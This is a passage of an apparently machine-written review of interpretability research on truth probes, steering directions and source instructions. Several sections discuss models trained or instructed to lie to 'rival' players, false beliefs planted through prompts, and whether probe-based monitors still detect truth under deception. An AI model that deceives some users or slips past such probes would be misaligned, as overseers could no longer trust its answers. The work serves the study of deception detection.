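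Steering with the two directions worked well on the same set of false paragraphs. With more weight on memory, 86.5% of Llama's answers matched those it would have given if explicitly told to use its own knowledge. With more weight on the passage, 93.0% matched those it would have given if told to use the passage. These rates count single answers, so they can't be compared with Minder and colleagues' 83%.

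The dispute matters less than it first appears when a passage contradicts the model's memory, because the model then has to give one answer or the other, and a single direction was enough to control which. Also, a direction that encodes the requested source would not necessarily separate questions by whether the two sources agree. Islam and colleagues' result is still a good reason not to treat $u$ as a general measure of how much a model relies on a passage.

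Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, also found that a few dimensions were enough to control a model's answer. They gave models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green" and looked for a subspace (a small set of directions) that controls which colour the model gives. In Qwen2.5-3B, one learned direction switched the colour in 88% of cases, two in 97% and four in all of them. A random direction and a difference of means each switched the colour in 58%. Subspaces learned on hypothetical statements also controlled colours in statements about beliefs and about the past. Both colours are in the prompt, though, so the model never has to choose between a passage and its memory.

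Conflicts within a model's memory show a different pattern. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on pairs of contradictory texts, such as two biographies naming different universities for the same person. The conflict appeared only in the final layers (from layer 40 of 48 in GPT-2 XL), and they found no evidence of a single circuit that resolves such conflicts. Their prompts contained no passage and no instruction about which version to use, so the middle layers had no basis for selecting one.

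### Does the model normally use this direction?

Moving activations along $u$ can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use $u$ to choose between passage and memory. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping values between two prompts along a learned direction can activate a normally dormant pathway. The learned direction combines two others. Values along the first differ between the prompts but have no effect on the output. Values along the second could change the output but are the same in both prompts.

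Suppose an activation consists of just these two numbers, in that order, and is (2, 0) in the source run and (0, 0) in the target run. The learned direction is the diagonal between them:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

The source's value along $v$ is $\sqrt{2}$, and the target's is 0. Moving the source's value into the target gives $(0, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$. The second number is now 1, though it was 0 in both original runs, and the output changes. An experimenter could easily conclude that the model stores the relevant difference along $v$.

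In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also covers reasonable explanations. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream, where $u$ lies, less prone to illusions than the inner activations of an MLP.

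A newer version of the criticism concerns how the direction is learned. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned directions with the simplest possible swap, which copies the entire activation and involves no learning. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews, a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire activation did, although one would expect a part to have less effect than the whole.

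Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation moves the answer by 10 units and a learned part moves it by 15, the rest must move it back by 5. A training objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will select a part like this, whose effect exceeds that of the whole. When they changed only the objective, to target the effect the network naturally produces, most of the excess disappeared.

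Minder and colleagues used an objective that rewards a larger effect. Pair accuracy wouldn't reveal an excessive effect, because it measures which answer the model gave, not how strongly the intervention pushed towards it. They also chose the values +6 and −6 because these worked well on a validation set, so the steering may push harder than an ordinary instruction.

Steering with fixed values answers one version of the objection, that the part copied from the source run during training might have carried some trace of the answer. The same value, +6, makes the model say "London" for one question and "Madagascar" for another. A constant can't contain either word, so moving along $u$ must affect which source the model uses.

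Fine-tuning can't have created the whole mechanism, because $u$ also works in the ordinary instruct model. But the fine-tuned and ordinary models share most of their weights and could share a dormant pathway.

The 0.908 correlation is the best evidence that the direction matters when the model isn't being steered. In Makelov and colleagues' construction, the two prompts would also have different values along $v$, but only because of a component that doesn't affect the output. There is no obvious reason for that difference to be larger in models that follow the instruction better. The correlation could still be a side effect of something else that separates good models from bad ones.

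A more direct test would use only values that occur naturally. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) ran such a test on a related question, how the stated authority of a claim affects the choice of source. The grass is "definitely purple" in one prompt and purple according to an unverified rumour in another. They computed an authority direction as a difference of means, using prompts in which the claim was true. Then, for pairs of prompts making a false claim, they swapped the two prompts' positions along this direction at eight layers.

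Shih and colleagues report that the swap closed 68% of the gap in how often the two prompts led to the passage's answer in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Random directions closed almost none of it. But their measure adds together the effects of swapping each way, so two perfect swaps would score 200%. On average, a single swap closed about 34%, 28% and 15% of the gap. The effect is real, particularly in Qwen, where it was far larger than any control, but most of the influence of authority evidently works through other mechanisms.

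The authority direction was also fairly specific to the topic. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from questions about colours closed 9%. In a test with facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one set identified high-authority prompts in the other with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but moving activations along it at any single layer barely changed the answers. Minder and colleagues' direction, which concerns an instruction rather than the credibility of a claim, generalised better across datasets. It is still unknown how much of an ordinary source instruction's effect passes through $u$.

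### What this means for a truth direction

In Llama-3.1-8B, the source instruction is in place by layer 16 of 32, before the passage's answer appears and before the remembered answer is fully present, so it can still affect processing in the second half of the network. These results don't fit an account in which the model carries both answers through the whole network and swaps one for the other in the last layer, which would require no change in earlier layers.

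Poulis and colleagues' truth probes also began to work on negated statements in the middle layers of the same model family, so an instruction takes effect at a depth where it could affect a truth signal. Setting the position along $u$ shifts that signal immediately unless the truth direction is perpendicular to $u$. In the two-dimensional example, a truth direction of $(0.8, -0.6)$ is perpendicular to $u$, so the activation scores 1 on it before and after steering. A truth direction of $(1, 0)$ overlaps with $u$, so the score changes from 2 to 4.4 when the model is steered towards the passage and to −2.8 when it is steered towards memory. Even if the directions are perpendicular, later layers can use the position along $u$ to change the truth signal.

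Minder and colleagues put the instruction after the passage, so it cannot affect the activations at the passage's tokens, which are identical under both instructions. A truth probe applied at the end of the passage would therefore give the same score under both, even if the instruction changed the representation of truth at later tokens.

Changing the answer a model reports doesn't always change the answer it uses in further inferences. Steele and colleagues added a rule that sends blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5-3B, a subspace trained to control the reported colour changed that colour every time but never changed the recipient. In a second model, Falcon3-3B, the recipient changed in 49% of cases. If selecting a source works similarly, a model might output "London" while still using Paris in further inferences.

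Minder and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether a truth direction changes. They scored the model's answers to questions, but they didn't ask it to judge whether statements were true, and they didn't measure how its activations differ between true and false statements.

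## How to tell whether a truth direction has changed

Minder and colleagues showed that a source instruction takes effect in the middle layers, where it could alter a truth signal. A researcher can test whether it does by giving a model the same statements under both instructions and comparing the activations. This comparison is easy to get wrong because some prompts make any change impossible, and an apparent change in the model can come from how the researcher trained the probe.

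### Four measurements

Researchers can train a probe under one prompt and apply it unchanged under another (a frozen probe), or train a new probe under each prompt (a refitted probe). The frozen probe shows whether an existing monitor would still work, and the refitted probe shows whether a linear classifier can find the information at all.

Start with how statements score on a frozen probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, summarise such scores as a margin:

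$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer and $a_i^{-}$ is the incorrect one. In the invented example about France, Paris scored 3 and London scored −2, so the margin is 5. If the two scores swap, the margin becomes −5, and the probe ranks the false statement above the true one.

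The margin is a safer measure than accuracy because an instruction may shift all the activations by the same amount. Suppose the scores for Paris, London and Rome each fall by 4, to −1, −6 and −6. A probe with its threshold at 0 now labels Paris false, so its accuracy drops. But the margin is still 5 and the AUROC is still 1, so the truth signal is intact and only the threshold needs to change.

Training a new probe under the changed prompt shows whether the truth direction has turned. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two probes trained under the same prompt on different examples will rarely have a cosine of 1, so the comparison needs a baseline, which comes from splitting one prompt's data in half, training a probe on each half and measuring the cosine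 between them.

Even with a baseline, the plain cosine can mislead. Activations vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in thousands of others, and a probe's weights in those other directions have almost no effect on its scores. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the cosine by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

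If two probes have weights (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the activations have variance 100 in the first dimension and 0.01 in the second, the plain cosine between the probes is (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6, which looks like a near reversal. Weighting each dimension by its variance gives a cosine of 99.96/100.04, or about 0.999, because the two probes rank almost every activation the same way. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one worked on the other, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

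The gap between true and false activations can also widen or narrow. Let $d$ be the vector from the average false activation to the average true one under the first instruction, $d'$ the same vector under the second, and $\theta$ the angle between them. A frozen difference-of-means probe measures the new gap only along the old direction, so

$$\frac{\text{new gap on the frozen probe}}{\text{old gap}} = \frac{\lVert d' \rVert}{\lVert d \rVert}\cos\theta$$

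If the gap grows by 20% while the direction turns by 60°, the ratio is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The frozen probe registers a 40% loss, although true and false statements are further apart than before. Beyond 90° the cosine is negative and the ranking reverses. Adarsh and colleagues compute the angle and the change in length separately for each statement, which avoids this confusion. (They square the lengths, so a ratio of 1.44 means a gap 1.2 times as wide.)

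The remaining possibility is that only the later layers or the output differ. A researcher can detect this only by repeating the measurements at every layer. The truth signal could well stay the same even when the answer changes. In one test from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model chose the wrong candidate value, yet a linear probe on its final layer recovered the correct one 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing.

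The next table shows what different combinations would mean if the instruction changed from "own knowledge" to "passage only" and the probes were for world truth.

| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | What this supports |
|---|---|---|
| Paris on top, same gap | Nearly the same direction | The instruction changes only the answer, or acts in later layers |
| Paris on top, different gap | Nearly the same direction | Statements score differently on the same direction |
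| London on top | Fails, or finds another direction | The old direction now tracks the passage or the prescribed answer |
| No consistent ranking | Works, at a large angle to the old direction | The truth direction has turned |
| No consistent ranking | Fails | A linear probe can't read world truth at this layer and token |

Even when the truth direction has turned, a single direction may still work under both instructions. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all their kinds of statement together did well on every kind. So when a frozen probe fails, it is worth training another on both prompts at once to check for a shared direction.

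### Where the instruction goes and which token to read

The rule that a token can't receive information from later ones is called causal attention. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard mechanism. Before the model turns its attention scores $s_{ij}$ into weights, it adds a mask $M_{ij}$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + M_{ik})}, \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \ \text{ if } j > i$$

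The weight $a_{ij}$ determines how much token $i$ takes from token $j$. It is exactly 0 when token $j$ comes after token $i$, because $\exp(-\infty) = 0$. This holds in every layer, so later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, even indirectly. Software that runs language models relies on this when it stores and reuses intermediate results for past tokens.

An instruction placed after a statement can't affect the model's activations at that statement's tokens, as with the passage in Minder and colleagues' prompts. A researcher who probed the statement's full stop under both instructions would get identical scores, apart from rounding error, and could mistake them for strong evidence of a stable truth direction.

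| Order of the prompt | Passage tokens | Statement tokens | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, passage, statement | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Passage, instruction, statement | Can't change | Can change | Can change |
| Passage, statement, instruction | Can't change | Can't change | Can change |

The restriction has a large effect on accuracy. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 models multiple-choice reading questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came last, about the same as with no passage. With the passage last, the final token could still attend to everything, but the model had processed the options without information from the passage. Models whose attention runs in both directions showed almost no gap between the two orders.

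Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy from 54.5% to 62.8%. The same method would suit a truth probe, with the statement placed once before the instruction and once after it. Because the first copy comes before the instruction, its score must be the same under both instructions, and any difference would point to a software error. The second copy's score can change. Repetition might itself affect the signal, so the experiment would also need a control that replaces the instruction with a neutral sentence.

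When the instruction comes first, instructions of different lengths put the statement at different positions. Jayabahu notes that matching their character counts doesn't guarantee equal token counts. The final token can also differ between prompts. Poulis and colleagues compared a prompt ending in a full stop with one ending in a colon, so they ran a control in which both ended in a full stop.

The choice of token also affects what a probe is likely to find. A probe at the last token before the answer may detect the word the model is about to produce. Lampinen and colleagues instead supplied the answer, "Yes" in one run and "No" in another, and read the activations on that word. This let them score both answers to each question, including the one the model wouldn't have given. The instruction may still influence the result, because the activations may still reflect whether the supplied answer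 is the one the model should give.

### Three labels that can coincide

Choosing the right token does not help if the probe has learned the wrong property. A probe learns from labels, so if two properties have the same labels throughout the training data, that data does not determine which property the probe will track on other data.

Suppose the passage is "The capital of France is Paris". The statement that the capital is Paris is true both in fact and according to the passage, so the model should answer "true" whether it is told to answer from the passage or from world knowledge. Statements that the capital is London or Rome are false in both senses, so the model should answer "false" under either instruction. World truth, passage truth and the required answer therefore have identical labels, and a "truth probe" trained on such data could be detecting any of the three.

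With the contradicting passage about London, using both instructions separates the prescribed answer from world truth and passage truth. The example includes Rome because world truth and passage truth are still exact opposites on the Paris and London statements alone.

Suppose a probe that follows the passage scores Paris, London and Rome at −2, 3 and −2, and a world-truth probe with its sign reversed scores them at −3, 2 and 2. Both put London above Paris. To get the AUROC for world truth, compare Paris, the only true statement, with each false one, counting a tie as half:

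- The passage-following probe loses to London and ties with Rome, for a world-truth AUROC of 0.25. Its passage-truth AUROC is 1, since London beats both of the others.
- The reversed probe loses both comparisons, for a world-truth AUROC of 0. Its passage-truth AUROC is 0.75, since London beats Paris and ties with Rome.

Without Rome, both probes would score 0 for world truth and 1 for passage truth. The next table lists what each mix of training examples can separate.

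| Passages | Statements | Instructions | World truth and passage truth | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | All three | Either or both | Identical | Identical to both |
| Contradicting | Paris, London | One | Exact opposites | Identical to one of them |
| Contradicting | Paris, London | Both | Exact opposites | Matches each half the time |
| Contradicting | All three | Both | Distinct, but never both true | Distinct from both |
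| Agreeing and contradicting | All three | Both | Every combination occurs | Distinct from both |

The proportions in the last row can make world truth and passage truth statistically independent. With one agreeing passage for every two contradicting ones, and all three statements judged after each, there are nine cases. In one, the statement is true both in fact and according to the passage. In two it is true only in fact, in two only according to the passage, and in four it is false in both senses. Each kind of truth then holds in a third of the cases, and both hold in a ninth, as independence requires. The prescribed answer still correlates with both, because it equals each of them under one instruction, so the informative cases are those where it differs from one of them.

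A probe could still get the labels right for the wrong reason, by tracking one of two other properties. The first is whether the passage mentions the city. A passage that also gives Rome as the capital of Italy would separate this property from passage truth. The second is the word the model should produce, which is the same as the prescribed answer if the model replies "true" or "false".

### Jayabahu's allies and rivals

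Jayabahu designed the game with the secret bit to study this problem. The model should report the bit truthfully to allies and reversed to rivals. Each prompt also supplies a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, to separate the answer from the word that expresses it. The probes read the last token before the answer.

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Training a probe for either one therefore produces the same weights. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROCs for them must add up to 1.

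For example, suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 1 and 4, and two with bit 0 score 3 and 6. The bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (4 against 3), so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the bit-0 trials are the positive ones, and they score higher in the other three pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Swapping the labels reverses every comparison, whatever the scores are.

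A probe that gets truth almost entirely wrong therefore matches the prescribed answer almost perfectly. Someone who reports only the probe's score on truth may conclude that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train several models, rewarding truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals, and only told other models to deceive rivals. For each model, one probe was trained on ally trials and another on both ally and rival trials. Both probes used the true bit as the label. The table gives their AUROCs for the true bit on new rival trials, at the final layer.

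| Model | False answers to rivals | Trained on allies only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the ally-only probe ranks nearly every rival trial backwards, while the other probe ranks all of them correctly from the same activations. So a linear probe could still read the true bit.

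In four models trained with rewards, the cosine between the better and worse probes' directions at the final layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. If the better probe were just the worse one with its sign flipped, the cosine would be about −1. In the early layers, the two directions were nearly the same. The ally-only probe ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers and reversed the ranking only in later layers, so testing a single layer could have led to either conclusion.

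Mistral had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and its ally-only probe still worked well, so aliasing doesn't necessarily make a probe reverse. Jayabahu found no simple rule for predicting the outcome from how often a model lies or how confident its answers are.

Training on both kinds of trial used about 700 examples, while training on allies only used about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers. The scores of 1.000 show that the bit is recoverable, but because the training sets differed in size, they don't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The method also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a new model may not have. This is less of a problem for source instructions, because researchers write the contradicting passages themselves and know the labels.

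Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They trained a probe on ordinary prompts together with prompts announcing an "opposite day", on which the model should give the wrong answer. The label was always factual truth, so a probe that tracked the expected answer would have done badly on the training data. Even this probe later reversed on some questions during certain conversations, so separating truth from the expected answer in training doesn't guarantee that a probe will track truth everywhere.

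### When a frozen and a refitted probe disagree

Jayabahu also wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, from a hint to an emphatic command, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B without training the model further. Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference version and kept it fixed for the other 14, then separately refitted a probe for each of those 14, again using only ally trials.

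The frozen probe's AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000 across wordings, while the refitted probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' results alone would suggest that wording has a large effect on the model's representation of truth. The gap was largest under the most emphatic version, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same trials. Both were perfectly accurate on ally trials, so the usual check on held-out data from the training condition did not reveal the difference.

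Under two versions, the model lied to rivals on about 80% of trials, yet the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080, so the rate of lying doesn't explain the spread in scores. Most of the apparent effect came from refitting on examples that couldn't separate truth from the prescribed answer. A study of source instructions would risk the same error if it refitted its probe under each instruction using only passages that agree with the model's knowledge.

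The activations differed between versions. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 versions produced activations that were further from the reference version's on rival trials than on ally trials. A frozen probe that still works therefore shows only that the ranking along one direction has been preserved, and the rest of the representation may have changed considerably.

A frozen probe can also be less informative than a refitted one. Jayabahu trained a probe on both allies and rivals, froze it, and applied it to a different task, where its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. Probes refitted on that task reached 1.000. The frozen probe's results alone would have wrongly suggested that the information was missing.

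### A fact the prompt doesn't state

That other task addresses the biggest limitation of the main experiment. When the prompt states the secret bit, a probe at the answer position might just be reading a stored copy of the digit. In the other task, the model has to work out the bit. For example, if queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 when P holds fewer items than Q, then the bit is 0. Some prompts say "more than" instead, so the model needs both the numbers and the rule to get the answer.

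In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe trained on both allies and rivals performed at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. A bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4, so the delay is good evidence that the probe wasn't copying a digit from the prompt. At layers 8 and 16, separate probes could already read which number was larger and which rule applied, both with an AUROC of 1.000, but the bit that depended on them was still unreadable. A probe trained on two of the task's four templates also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28.

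In this version, though, the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials and answered 73.3% of ally trials correctly, and three attempts to train models on the task with rewards failed. So the most striking result, a model that always deceives rivals and an ally-only probe that scores near 0, comes only from the game in which the prompt states the bit.

Both versions also differ from the case where a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. The bit is true only because the prompt makes it so, which puts it closer to passage truth than to world truth, and the model learned nothing in training that conflicts with it. The game therefore shows how a probe can detect the prescribed answer instead of the truth, but not what happens to knowledge from training when the prompt contradicts it.

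### Information that a model holds but may not use

A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Jayabahu tested this by adding each probe's direction to the activations at layer 32 of an instructed Gemma-2-9B. When the true bit was 1, pushing along the ally-only direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%. The direction trained on both kinds of trial measured truth much better, but pushing along it moved that share only between 37% and 52%. When the true bit was 0, pushing along the direction trained on both kinds never produced a truthful answer.

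Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar mismatch with a single truth probe. They split the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of features, then ranked the features by how strongly they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

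They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that were on both lists changed 13% of answers, removing 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The features that mattered only to the probe had the largest effect on the probe's score. A probe's reading can therefore change a lot with little effect on the model's answers.

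Conversely, a layer may be involved in an instruction's effect even if a probe finds no trace of that effect there. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the model's answer, although probes found little information about the count there. In the final layer, probes could easily decode the count from activations that no longer affected the answer.

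A probe's accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model believes what the probe detects. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. It argues that accuracy and coherence aren't enough, because many structures in a network might satisfy both. A high AUROC on statements about capitals is evidence only of accuracy on one subject.

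A probe may also succeed by using information that the prompt supplies, which could be mistaken for the model's own representation of truth. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's input fully determines its activations, and recommends checking how well a classifier could do by reconstructing the answer from the input. If the passage says that London is the capital of France, a passage-truth probe may succeed because the activations store a copy of the word "London". A world-truth probe's success is harder to explain this way, because the prompt doesn't say that Paris is the capital.

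To test whether a source instruction changes how the model uses a truth direction, researchers would need to intervene on that direction under both instructions. A world-truth direction might separate Paris from London equally well under both, but affect the answer only when the model is answering from its own knowledge. Frozen and refitted probes would then show no change, even though the instruction had changed how the model uses the information.

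## Truth probes when a passage is present

The most direct experiment would keep a contradicting passage in the prompt, change only the instruction about which source to use, and apply both a frozen and a refitted probe for world truth. A limited literature search found no study that does this. Researchers have mostly varied the passage instead. Their results are still relevant because an instruction to ignore a false passage might restore the truth signal if the passage reverses it, but there would be nothing to restore if the passage left the signal unchanged.

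Related work, including *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), uses probes to detect whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. Such a probe could work equally well whether or not the truth signal changed.

### A false fact in the system prompt

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) came closest to the missing experiment in *Believe It or Not*, which compared ways of making a language model believe something false. One way was to argue for the false claim in a system prompt, the text that a developer puts before a conversation. Such a prompt works much like a contradicting passage. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote 20 persuasive prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one.

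They planted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, of four kinds:

- events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- earlier events that are false but conceivable, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022;
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
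- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

The truth probe was a logistic regression on layer 35, trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. Slocum and colleagues then asked about each planted claim and supplied the planted answer and the real one in turn. They counted a reversal only if the probe rated the planted answer true and the real answer false. With the false system prompt, reversals happened most of the time for every kind of claim except the egregious ones.

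So a believable false text can make a truth probe's output agree with the text, even when the probe was trained on unrelated data. An ordinary passage might have a weaker effect, since these prompts were written to persuade and models weight system prompts more heavily than retrieved documents. The claims about events after the training cutoff also don't contradict anything the model learned, so the other groups of claims are better evidence about what happens when a text conflicts with the model's memory.

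Slocum and colleagues also tried something close to a source instruction, telling the model to "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". With this instruction, the model gave the planted answer much less often. They scored only its answers and did not apply the truth probe under this instruction.

| Prompt | Model's answers | Truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the false claim | Usually follow the claim | Usually rates the claim true and the real fact false, except for egregious claims |
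| Also tells the model to answer from what it believes | Follow the claim much less often | Not measured |

If the probe had gone back to the real fact along with the answers, the instruction would have changed the truth signal. If it had stayed with the planted claim, the instruction would have changed only the answer. (Even then, the test would not have been clean, because the instruction also told the model that someone had trained it on something false.)

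Slocum and colleagues conclude that the model's underlying belief never changed, because the model backed away from the planted claim. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the probe having switched to classifying the claim as true, unless the probe measures something like "true in this conversation" and the model stores what it learned in training separately.

Another of their experiments supports this reading. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, each about a different subject, and added 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They then trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. A probe couldn't succeed by detecting that the prompt had mentioned a claim, because the prompts mentioned true claims too. Planting both true and false claims is the same precaution as mixing agreeing and contradicting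 passages.

These probes identified most of the planted falsehoods as false. The exceptions were plausible claims that the researchers had planted by fine-tuning the model on synthetic documents rather than by prompting it. A linear probe could therefore still read world truth with the false prompt in place, but only one trained on planted claims did so reliably. Slocum and colleagues caution that such a probe may detect an incidental difference between planted and genuine facts rather than the model's disbelief in the planted ones.

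### Stories and conversations

False text doesn't always have this effect. Lampinen and colleagues tested Gemma 3 27B with the probe they had trained on both ordinary and "opposite day" prompts. In one conversation, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Afterwards, the probe scored false answers to questions on that topic above true ones, while its scores on basic science questions hardly changed.

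They then replaced the conversation with a request for a science-fiction story and the resulting story. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the probe's scores on related questions barely changed. A story in which a language model with the same name as the model under test becomes conscious changed the scores more, but still much less than the conversations did.

A user who asks for fiction has indicated that the text isn't a claim about the world. A passage in a source-instruction experiment usually comes with no such indication, which makes it more like Slocum and colleagues' system prompts. It differs from the chakra conversation, where the false claims appear as the assistant's own words. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that prompts giving the model a persona can shift the truth signal without completely reversing it.

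Lampinen and colleagues also found weaker shifts in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and little change in the 4-billion-parameter version. If a truth probe holds steady in a small model, that is therefore poor evidence that it would hold steady in a larger one.

### Taking a premise as asserted, or weighing it

A model given a false sentence might treat it as true when evaluating later sentences, or it might discount it because of what it learned in training. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test to distinguish these possibilities. Each item has one or more premises followed by a hypothesis, and a truth probe scores the hypothesis.

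Some items came from school science questions. One asks why visibility falls in heavy fog and offers two answers, that water vapour near the ground absorbs the light or that water droplets scatter it. Premises follow, such as "The statement 'Fog is made of water droplets.' is correct." The hypothesis then states that one of the two answers is correct. If "correct" is changed to "incorrect" in a premise, the premise contradicts something the model probably knows, so it is somewhat like a contradicting passage.

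The other items describe pictures that the model isn't given. A premise might describe four children playing in some water, and the hypothesis might be that they are wet. The model has no knowledge of its own to compare with the premise.

Let $p(h)$ be the probe's probability for the hypothesis alone, $p(h; q^{+})$ the probability after a premise marked correct, and $p(h; q^{-})$ the probability after the same premise marked incorrect. The premise effect is

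$$PE = p(h; q^{+}) - p(h)$$

Two error scores then express the opposite expectations, in multiples of the premise effect:

$$E_3 = \max\left\{\frac{p(h; q^{-}) - p(h)}{PE},\ 0\right\} \qquad E_4 = \left|\frac{p(h; q^{-}) - p(h; q^{+})}{PE}\right|$$

$E_3$ penalises a probe that still treats the premise as support after the text has denied it. It should be 0 if the model takes the text at its word. $E_4$ penalises any difference between the affirmed and the denied premise, so it should be 0 if the model relies on its own view of the premise and disregards the label. Both can't be 0 at once. As an invented example, suppose that $p(h)$ is 0.5 and that the affirmed premise raises it to 0.8:

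| Probability after "incorrect" | $E_3$ | $E_4$ | What the denial did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Removed most of the support |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Removed all of it |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.33 | Counted against the hypothesis |

The next table gives Schouten and colleagues' average results for logistic-regression probes trained on items with affirmed premises, each probe at its most accurate layer. The affirmed premises imply the "supported" hypotheses and rule out the "contradicted" ones.

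| Model and items | Supported: premise "correct" | Supported: premise "incorrect" | Contradicted: premise "correct" | Contradicted: premise "incorrect" | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, science | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Llama-2-13B, science | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B, pictures | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
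| Llama-2-13B, pictures | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

On the science items, denying true premises cut the gap between right and wrong answers from 0.82 to 0.20 in the smaller model and from 0.78 to 0.33 in the larger one. The probe's output mostly followed the text, even though the text contradicted elementary facts.

Right answers still scored higher than wrong ones, but this doesn't show that the model's own knowledge overrode the text. Denying that fog consists of water droplets removes a reason for one answer without making the other correct, so a model that treated the whole prompt as true could still favor the right answer. In the France example, by contrast, the passage directly asserts a competing answer.

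For the picture items, the word "incorrect" had little effect on the probe's output. By the logic of $E_4$, this would mean that the model was relying on its background knowledge of the premise, but it has none about a picture it can't see. If background knowledge explained low $E_4$ scores, they should appear on the science items, and the pattern is the reverse. A low $E_4$ can evidently also mean that the denial had little effect even without background knowledge to override it.

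A known flaw in the picture dataset may contribute. The wording of a hypothesis often indicates whether the premise supports it, so a probe can partly separate the two groups without using the premise. One kind of probe, trained without premises on Llama-2-7B, reached 63% accuracy on the picture items even though the premises had very little effect on its output.

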